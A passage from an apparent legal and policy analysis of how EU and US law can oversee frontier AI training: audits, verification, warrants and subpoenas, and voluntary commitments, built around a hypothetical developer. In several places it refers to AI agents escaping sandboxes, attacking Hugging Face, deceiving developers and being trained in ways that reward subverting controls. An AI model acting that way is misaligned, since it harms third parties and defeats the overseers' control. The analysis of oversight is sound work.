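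If Larkfield sells only in the United States and blocks European customers, it never becomes the model's provider under the Act. It doesn't have to notify the Commission or answer its questions, however capable the model is. If one of its agents broke into a German company, German prosecutors could investigate the hacking, but the Commission would probably have no right to evaluate the model.

The Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. If an American consultancy used Larkfield's model to write a report for a client in Munich, that rule could apply to the consultancy's system. But the rule wouldn't obviously make Larkfield the provider of a model on the EU market, and the Commission can use Articles 91 to 93 against Larkfield only if it is one.

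Larkfield would find it harder to stay outside the Act if it let anyone download the model's parameters. Free downloads can count as placing a model on the market if they are part of a commercial activity, and an open licence does not exempt a systemic-risk model.

Doing business in Europe makes a developer more vulnerable to pressure, but doesn't bring all its models under the Act. If Larkfield sold an old model in the EU and kept a new one for American customers, the Commission could ask for enough information to check that the two were separate. It could base a fine for misleading answers on Larkfield's worldwide turnover, including revenue from the new model. But if the models were separate, the Commission would have no clear right to evaluate the new one.

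The gap also applies to models trained in Europe, because the place of training matters so little. If Larkfield trained a model in a rented data centre in Finland and sold it only to Americans, the Commission would have no clearer right to examine the training run than if it had taken place in Texas.

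## What do American laws and bills require?

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act. For a little over a year, a federal executive order required developers to report their largest training runs to the government, including planned ones. Since that order ended, states have created most of the new duties.

### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. A company had to describe its current and planned training, how it protected that training from theft, who held the model's parameters and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a capacity above 10^20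 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips at their maximum rated speed.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, so reporting was mandatory. Larkfield would have had to report its run of just over 10^26 FLOP while still planning it. But the order set up no routine checks of the reports, so a company that left out a run might well have gone undetected.

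The Commerce Department collected some reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule to make them quarterly but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Illinois's annual audit

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The law, SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The audit requirement applies only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

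Each year, the developer must hire an independent auditor to judge whether it has substantially complied with the Act. Cooley, another law firm, says the auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, identifies material deviations and may recommend improvements. Auditors must have suitable expertise, be free of certain conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards, which barely exist for AI training. Larkfield would also choose its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

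Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The public version will probably reveal more than OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood did, because Larkfield can't limit it to a broad summary.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is only about 2% of what Larkfield would spend on computing for its training run. A public finding that Larkfield broke its own safety rules might worry the company more than the fine.

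Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay leaves time to build auditing expertise. The delay also means that the Act won't require an audit of any 2026 training run while the engineers still remember it clearly.

### California and New York

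California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as Illinois. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. They have to disclose how far outsiders took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to hire an auditor. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

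SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would not have met that definition, though it might have qualified under a separate category for models that deceive their developers.

New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act to follow California's SB 53 closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, as Illinois does. Cooley notes that New York and Illinois also require large developers to file registration details and help pay for the scheme. Advocates wanted both the California and New York laws to require audits, but MultiState reports that the requirement was removed from both.

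Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies that certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would force Larkfield to have its training audited, although SB 813 would give it a financial reason to seek certification.

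### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The most detailed audit proposal in Congress is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and sorts their developers into three tiers. The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Outside check |
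|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold | None |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | An annual audit of compliance with the developer's own framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

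The bill adds together the compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so Larkfield could not stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

Counting spending as well as revenue is sensible, because a company can train a dangerous model long before it has much revenue. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI would not be subject to Illinois's audit requirement but would be subject to the federal one.

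The annual auditor could see all the records, systems and staff "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but Larkfield could require the auditor to read the records on its premises and take no notes. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's pay could not depend on the result, but a fixed fee would satisfy that rule, as it would the payment condition in the researchers' open letter.

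### Checking a plan or judging it

Under the bill, the annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, while a licensed verifier can judge whether the framework is adequate. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework that staff will review any escape from the sandbox within 24 hours, and they always do. The auditor would report that Larkfield had complied. A verifier could object that 24 hours is too long, since an escaped agent can do a lot of damage in a day.

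Now suppose Larkfield promises to stop a run within ten minutes of an escape, but takes fifteen. Larkfield is much safer than before, but the auditor may have to report a deviation. An audit that only checks compliance therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. The FRONTIER Act would limit this incentive by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks.

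Illinois's audit mostly checks compliance. The law does not define how much risk is acceptable, so the auditor has no standard for rejecting a weak plan that covers everything the law lists. Cooley writes that AI audits involve verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures", and an auditor who tests internal controls may learn something about how well those measures work.

The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO), to judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, an autonomous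 cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades human control.

The bill gives no formula. On the simplest reading, a model passes if

B > p × C

where B is its expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and C the cost of one. If Larkfield's model promised $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, it would pass at any probability below 4%. Many people would consider a 3% chance of catastrophe intolerable, especially if Larkfield's customers got the benefits and strangers bore the risk. Nobody can yet measure p reliably either. One verifier might estimate 1% and another 10%, and Larkfield could hire the first.

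### Licensing the verifiers

The Under Secretary would license verifiers and write rules on their funding and independence. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, and the Under Secretary could license the applicant only if every part of the plan was adequate.

A verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. Larkfield could not edit the government's copy. It could redact the public version, but if the U.S. Attorney General or the attorney general of a participating state complained that the redactions went too far, the Under Secretary would rule within 30 days. These terms are much stronger than those METR and Apollo negotiated with OpenAI.

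The bill would probably make a false report more likely to be discovered and give the verifier more to lose from one. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated readings. A verifier would lose its licence if it passed a developer whose safeguards were inadequate, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But Larkfield would still choose its verifier, which could lose a client by reporting bad news. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so they have less to lose from a false report. Some protection is probably necessary to persuade anyone to take the job.

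The bill does not plainly require Larkfield to make the changes the verifier recommends, though the Under Secretary's rules might. Larkfield must describe within 14 days what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier must then give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order. Fathom (2026), which promotes licensed verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix shortcomings before that point.

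Breaking the audit or verification rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. A refusal lasting 100 days could therefore cost $100 million, far more than it would under the Illinois law.

The new office might struggle to do all this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts, while the introduced bill does little more than define the Under Secretary's post. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of the register. Even if the bill passed in January 2027 and the office met every deadline, verification would probably not become compulsory before the second half of 2028.

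### Government reviewers or private ones?

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before releasing it, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. Gottheimer thinks private testers can help but cannot replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

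He is probably right about clearances, which matter when a test concerns classified knowledge of weapons. Capacity is a problem for the government too. If the NSA had too few staff to finish a compulsory review in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set out a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of placing strict requirements on companies.

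### Should federal rules override state laws?

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill that would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

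The FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no three-year limit. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new" because the law is already in force. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. The sponsors evidently meant to override them, but a court would start with the bill's text.

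General laws would survive, so the bill would probably not block California's suit against OpenAI.

The case for a single standard is that developers could otherwise face fifty sets of definitions and deadlines. So far the burden looks modest because the three state laws are so alike. A duplicate audit would add little to the cost of a training run. Conflicting rules would be a bigger problem, because a company could not comply with both states if one required it to publish something the other required it to keep secret.

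Preemption could also leave a gap, because the clause has no delayed start. The state duties could lapse as soon as the bill became law, while the federal government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and developers would have a year to publish frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Anyone could report a safety incident under the bill, but if an engineer discovered that Larkfield had misled its auditor, that might not count as an incident.

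Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. Illinois could then keep its audit if it was more protective than the federal one. That could be hard to judge, because Illinois's revenue threshold and the federal tiers would each cover some companies that the other misses. Trahan had not released the text of the revised bill by 26 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

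H.R. 9925 will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, and it had apparently not reached the House floor by the start of December. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill requiring audits, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto, so Obernolte's support still matters.

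### Which of these rules reach training?

| Law or proposal | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting rule (revoked) | Reports on current and planned runs | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No notice of a run | Summaries of risk assessments | A public report with each new model |
| SB 315 | No notice of a run; the audit covers any commitments in the framework | Summaries of risk assessments; annual audit | A public report; annual audit |
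| SB 813 (as introduced) | Depends on the certifying body | Depends on the certifying body | Voluntary certification |
| AB 1405 (as introduced) | Regulates auditors only | Regulates auditors only | Regulates auditors only |
| H.R. 9925 (as introduced) | Developers must register; verifiers can examine training that affects catastrophic risk | Summaries of risk assessments; verification for the largest developers | A public report; audit and verification by tier |
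| American AI Security Act (proposed) | Information about training, supplied before release | No review | Review by the NSA |
| June 2026 executive order | No duty | No duty | Voluntary access |

An Illinois auditor's access to Larkfield's reward code would depend largely on what Larkfield had written in its framework. If Larkfield had promised that training would not reward subversion, the auditor would need the code to check. If the framework didn't mention rewards, Larkfield could argue that the code was irrelevant. A federal verifier would have a stronger claim to see the code, because a model that has learned to subvert its controls is more likely to evade them.

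H.R. 9925 would also treat any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if it caused no injury. That would probably cover an agent that escaped while a company was training or testing it, if the model was already above the compute threshold and in use.

Under the bill, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has registered. Registration requires the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, but no information about its training runs. A developer has 90 days to register after it first qualifies as large. If Larkfield qualified only when it began its first big run, which would last about 96 days, it could nearly finish the run before it had to register.

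For now, Larkfield could apparently start that run in Texas without notifying any American authority, though it would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to sell the model in France.

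## When can officials inspect without the developer's consent?

An American official might still hear about Larkfield's Texas run from an engineer and want to inspect it. If Larkfield objects, the official must comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches. The amendment constrains only the government, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so it does not apply to the terms OpenAI set for Apollo or METR.

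### Why inspectors usually need a warrant

In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials must follow a warrant procedure to force their way into the parts of a business that are closed to the public, or to prosecute the owner for keeping them out. The Court overturned the conviction of a business owner who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a routine inspection of the city's buildings. On the same day, it reached the same result for homes in *Camara v. Municipal Court*.

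Three years later Congress passed a workplace-safety law that let inspectors enter almost any workplace and didn't mention warrants. In September 1975 an inspector arrived at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Mr Barlow asked for a warrant and turned the inspector away when he had none. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in Barlow's favor in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978).

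The Court expected the ruling to cause little trouble because most businesses would agree to inspections. The dissenting judges in *See* cited some evidence against this from a voluntary programme of home inspections in Portland, Oregon, where residents refused 2,540 of 16,171 requests, or about one in six. An AI developer has more to keep secret from its rivals than a householder does, which gives it a reason to refuse, though refusing would also look bad.

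To get a criminal warrant, an officer must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place. To get an administrative warrant, an agency has to show only that it chose the site under reasonable standards. For example, it could plan to inspect every developer with a training run above 10^26 FLOP once a year, in random order, and get a warrant for Larkfield when its turn came, without suspecting the company of wrongdoing. The judge can issue the warrant without telling Larkfield, so the visit can be a surprise. Because the judge then hears only the agency's side, OSHRC (1985), the federal commission that hears workplace-safety disputes, warned that officials must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court.

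Officials can't use an administrative warrant, which is easier to get, to avoid meeting the standard for a criminal warrant. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused an administrative warrant for an immigration raid on a workplace because the government had to meet the criminal standard, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*. A court would probably also refuse an administrative warrant to prosecutors who suspected Larkfield's engineers of hacking.

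To get an administrative warrant, officials also need a statute that authorises the inspection. A workplace-safety inspector could get a warrant to check the wiring in Larkfield's data centre, but not to read Larkfield's reward code. The state laws on frontier AI rely on reports and audits rather than visits by officials. For now, the lack of an inspection statute is a bigger obstacle than the Fourth Amendment.

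### The exception for closely regulated industries

In a few industries, inspectors don't need a warrant at all. In November 1982 five police officers walked into Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the vehicles he had bought. He had neither. They copied serial numbers from the cars, found that some were stolen, and arrested him. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the search because people who enter a closely regulated business can expect less privacy there. It set three conditions:

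- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
- The statute does the job of a warrant. It tells owners to expect regular inspections for specific purposes, and it limits the inspectors' choice of time, place and scope.

New York met the second condition because stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly, so inspectors who gave notice would find nothing.

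The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. Los Angeles let police read hotels' guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused could get six months in jail. The Court struck down this rule by five votes to four, holding that an owner must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated. In 45 years it had recognised only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards), and hotels, unlike those, were not "intrinsically dangerous".

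Lower courts still consider adding industries to the list of those that are closely regulated. In *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, added California's massage businesses. In 2024, the Tenth Circuit sent a Kansas case back to the trial court to decide whether an animal business was closely regulated. The state required the business's owner to make the premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. Business groups are pushing for a narrower exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, argues in its *Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* that a trial court read the exception too broadly.

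### Would frontier AI qualify?

Supporters could cite a footnote in *Burger*, which repeats a point from an earlier case about mines. It says it would be absurd if a new industry with enormous safety risks, such as nuclear power, could never qualify for warrantless inspection just because its regulation was recent. Supporters could also distinguish AI from hotels. The danger in a hotel comes from guests who misuse it, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without anyone telling them to. If massage businesses are risky enough to qualify, a company training agents that can break into other people's systems presumably is too.

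Besides danger, courts consider the history of inspections without a warrant, how extensive the regulation is, and whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, according to a summary of the Kansas case on animallaw.info. AI training has no history of such inspections. Larkfield doesn't need a licence to train a model, and its duties under state law would not lead it to expect an inspection. A court would probably decide that frontier AI does not qualify today.

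A federal licensing law with regular inspections could change that, since AI would then look much more like nuclear power. The government would easily show a substantial interest, but it would have a harder time showing that inspections without a warrant are necessary. It could argue that Larkfield can delete logs in seconds, but Los Angeles made the same argument about hotel registers and lost. The Court replied that police could get a warrant without notice, or guard the register until a hearing. Larkfield also couldn't hide 30,000 chips overnight. The case for surprise visits without a warrant is stronger for fine-tuning, which may be over in hours.

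To meet the third condition, the law might allow four visits a year while a large run is under way and limit them to chip logs, reward code and incident records. The Supreme Court has approved a mine inspection scheme that required at least four inspections a year. The law should also state what happens if Larkfield refuses. In an early case about liquor dealers, the Court disapproved of a search because Congress had set a penalty for refusing entry but had not authorised inspectors to go in anyway.

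Continuous monitoring might be harder to defend than inspection visits. The Liberty Justice Center's Supreme Court brief in *Thompson v. Wilson* objects to constant GPS tracking of lobster boats and argues that even closely regulated businesses should get a chance to seek review before they have to comply. Software that reported Larkfield's chip use to the government around the clock would raise the same dispute.

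The exception has limited practical importance because a judge would usually grant the inspector a warrant anyway. Congress could also avoid the question by making an inspection part of getting a licence to train, since the Court in *See* did not challenge licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business opens or sells a product.

### Demands for documents

Officials can also send a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, without visiting in person. Many agencies can issue one without a judge's approval or any evidence of a violation. A 2002 Justice Department report, which the Court cited in *Patel*, counted about 335 such powers in the federal government.

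A subpoena must be limited in scope, relevant to the agency's purpose and specific enough that complying is not unreasonably burdensome. Larkfield can ask for a review of the subpoena before it faces any penalty for refusing. With the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, a company first asks the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If that fails and the company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to order compliance. California's attorney general must also go to court to enforce a subpoena. Larkfield could therefore delay for months. It could not refuse on the ground that the documents are incriminating, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination.

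Both authorities used these powers in 2026. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about security incidents and risks involving its models, as part of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI did not publicly object, and a spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The state sued the company less than seven weeks later.

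The lawsuit's figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI's own statement to Bonta's office, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The inquiry therefore produced a number that the public had not seen.

The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October as part of an investigation it opened in the summer (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source who said the agency wants documents on incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and plans to question senior executives.

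The FTC is interested in marketing because it can punish companies for deceiving consumers. It can therefore ask for records that would show whether a public claim was true. If Larkfield had advertised that its training never rewarded subversion, the FTC would have a good reason to demand the reward code. Larkfield could argue that the code was irrelevant if it had said nothing on the subject.

A subpoena has the same weakness as the Commission's requests under the AI Act, because Larkfield's own staff gather the documents. Lying or destroying records can be a crime, which deters most companies. But even an honest search can miss a training run stored under an odd name, which an inspector looking at the machines might find.

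### Can a developer refuse to state its opinion of the risk?

Larkfield might use the First Amendment, which protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, to challenge SB 53's requirement that it give California summaries of risk. It could argue that the state may not force it to say whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, because that is a judgement on which experts disagree, not a fact like the number of chips in a training run.

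Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, support this argument. NetChoice v. Bonta (2024) concerned a state law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court found the requirement probably unconstitutional, even though the assessments would have gone to the state rather than the public, partly because it compelled companies to give opinions about harm. A few weeks later, in X Corp. v. Bonta, the court sided with a social media company that objected to reporting how it defined categories such as hate speech.

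California would first cite Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under Zauderer, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. The amount of compute a run used and the number of agents that left the sandbox would probably count as factual. The state could also argue that the Ninth Circuit cases concerned companies' views of other people's speech, whereas Larkfield would be describing its own machines, much as a drug company reports side effects.

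This reply is fairly convincing when the law requires a developer to disclose facts, and less so when it requires the developer to state a verdict. The Supreme Court read Zauderer narrowly in 2018, when it sided with pregnancy centres that objected to notices California required them to post. A legislature would be safer if it demanded test results and incident records and left the conclusion to an official or auditor. The compelled-speech objection has little force against a subpoena for existing documents. If a Larkfield engineer has already written that a run is dangerous, handing over the memo does not require the company to express a new opinion.

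### How Europe handles inspections

The AI Act doesn't list entering premises among the Commission's powers, but the Commission's competition inspectors have raided companies for decades. Under Regulation 1/2003, they can search offices, copy records in any form, seal rooms and ask staff to explain documents. A company can turn them away if they carry only a written authorisation. If the Commission has issued a formal decision ordering the inspection, the company must submit and can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover for refusing, which is up to €200 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

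The inspectors can't force entry themselves. National authorities must help them, with police if necessary, and in some countries this help requires a court's authorisation. The national judge checks that the Commission's decision is genuine and that the planned force is not arbitrary or excessive, but can't decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU courts can review the decision itself.

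The Commission therefore does not need a judge to approve the inspection decision itself, but it does need reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. An American inspector seeking an administrative warrant needs a judge's approval but does not have to suspect a violation. The American rule would be more useful for routine checks of AI training, because a regulator could inspect a developer that had given no sign of trouble.

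Business premises also have some protection under the European Convention on Human Rights. In Société Colas Est v. France (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that French officials had violated the right to respect for the home when they took documents from companies' offices without a court's authorisation. In Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic (2014), it found a violation where no judge had approved a competition inspection beforehand or properly examined it afterwards. Thorough court review afterwards can be enough, and the EU's Court of Justice relied on this in 2015 when it upheld the Commission's inspection system in a case brought by Deutsche Bahn. A similar right of entry for the EU's AI Office, subject to the same review, would probably be lawful.

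### An inspector at a rented data centre

Suppose Congress authorises inspections of AI training, and an inspector arrives unannounced at a data centre in Texas. Northmere, a hypothetical cloud company, owns the data centre. Larkfield rents 30,000 of the chips, some of them in a locked cage that only Larkfield's staff use. The inspector has no warrant, and the law creates no exception to the warrant requirement.

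Northmere's site manager can refuse to let the inspector past the lobby. The manager can also consent, but only on Northmere's behalf. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's house, and in 1964 that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. Larkfield's cage is a similar case. Larkfield's files on Northmere's servers are probably protected too, and the federal Stored Communications Act separately limits when a cloud company can give a customer's stored data to the government.

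| What the inspector wants to see | Whose rights are mainly at stake | Who can refuse without a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Halls, power and cooling equipment | Northmere's | Northmere |
| Northmere's records of Larkfield's chip and power use | Northmere's | Northmere |
| The locked cage | Larkfield's | Larkfield; Northmere can also keep the inspector out of the building |
| Code, checkpoints and training logs | Larkfield's | Larkfield |
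| Customers' conversations in those logs | Larkfield's, and possibly the customers' | Larkfield; the customers' position is unclear |

Larkfield would have the most trouble protecting its chip-use records. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment usually doesn't protect records that another company keeps about someone. The Supreme Court made an exception in Carpenter v. United States (2018), where the government had obtained 12,898 location points covering 127 days from a man's phone company. Larkfield might argue that three months of chip logs are just as revealing, but the Court was concerned with a person's movements, so the argument would probably fail. If Northmere agreed, the inspector could check, without asking Larkfield, whether the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

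Northmere may have little else to offer inspectors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which considers using cloud companies to enforce AI rules, notes that confidential computing limits how much of a customer's data those companies can see. If Larkfield uses it, Northmere could give inspectors access to the whole building and still be unable to show them the reward code.

If the inspector returns with a warrant that covers both the building and Larkfield's records, neither company can lawfully keep the inspector out. The inspector might still need a subpoena or court order to make Larkfield decrypt its files. The warrant should also specify how to handle customers' conversations. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) describes how regulators' demands on companies such as Uber and Airbnb give the government growing amounts of data about individuals. An inspection of an AI developer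 could do the same.

In an emergency, the inspector might not have to wait for a warrant. If one of Larkfield's agents were attacking a hospital from those servers, officials could probably enter without one to deal with the attack, but could not stay to audit last month's training.

An official who isn't in a hurry might learn more by sending each company a demand for information. The FTC did this in January 2024, when it ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). Northmere's bills would show how many chips Larkfield had rented and for how long. If Larkfield's list of training runs accounted for only half of that time, the official could ask how Larkfield had used the rest.

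## Does a developer's agreement change the legal character of oversight?

Larkfield could avoid most of these disputes by letting the inspector in. But if a company agrees to oversight and later changes its mind, what happens next depends mainly on the form of its agreement.

Suppose Larkfield agrees that Calder, a hypothetical non-profit assessor, may halt any training run that passes 10^26 FLOP. Larkfield then starts a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which passes that threshold on day 96. Calder dislikes what it has seen in the agents' outputs and tells Larkfield to stop, but Larkfield refuses. At the same speed, the run will finish in another 29 days, so a remedy that takes longer than that will come too late to stop it.

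Larkfield could have made its promise in any of five ways. All but the last row of the table assume American law.

| Form of agreement | Who can enforce it | Can Larkfield withdraw? | What can follow the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Nobody directly; regulators, if the pledge deceived people | Yes | Bad publicity; possibly a deception case, long after the run |
| Private contract | Calder | Only as the contract allows, but Larkfield can break it and pay | Damages, probably tiny; an order to stop, if a judge agrees |
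| Condition of a licence or public contract | The government body that granted it | Yes, by giving up the licence or contract | Loss of the licence or contract; any fines the law provides |
| Court-approved settlement | The parties, through the court | Only with the court's permission | Contempt of court, with fines that can grow daily |
| Commitment under Article 93 of the AI Act | The European Commission | Not alone, once the Commission has made it binding | Probably a fine; possibly limits on selling the model |

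### A public pledge

In 2023, 15 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The first seven companies limited their commitments to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, so a new model that only matched the best was not covered.

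A pledge like this usually isn't a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. People who lose money by relying on a promise can sometimes sue, but Calder would struggle to show that it had lost any. Larkfield can therefore withdraw the pledge by announcing that it has done so. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI developers revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. The White House Accord has the same weakness.

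Larkfield takes a bigger legal risk if it breaks the pledge while still advertising it. In deception cases, the FTC looks for statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this test against companies that broke their privacy promises. Facebook settled one such case in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

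No court appears to have decided whether breaking a promise about AI training is deceptive, so applying the privacy cases to Larkfield is an inference. The FTC's case would be strongest if Larkfield's website still said that outsiders could halt its largest runs while the company was ignoring Calder. The case would be much weaker if Larkfield had made the promise sincerely and deleted it before refusing. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A bank buying a coding agent might care who could halt Larkfield's training, but most chatbot users have probably never thought about it.

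In 2002 California's Supreme Court let a campaigner sue Nike over its public claims about conditions in the factories where suppliers made its products. Nike later settled for $1.5 million, before any court ruled on whether the claims were false.

Deception law would still be too slow to stop the training run. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It can issue an order, often lasting 20 years, that bars the company from misleading people, and it can seek fines if the company disobeys.

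Larkfield's promise would be easier to enforce if it were in the safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to publish, because California can penalise a developer for breaking its framework without proving that the developer misled anyone. But developers can change their frameworks. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer would have 30 days after a material change to publish its reasons. Larkfield could therefore drop the promise on day 95 and not explain why until day 125, when the run finishes.

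### Why a contract may not produce a halt

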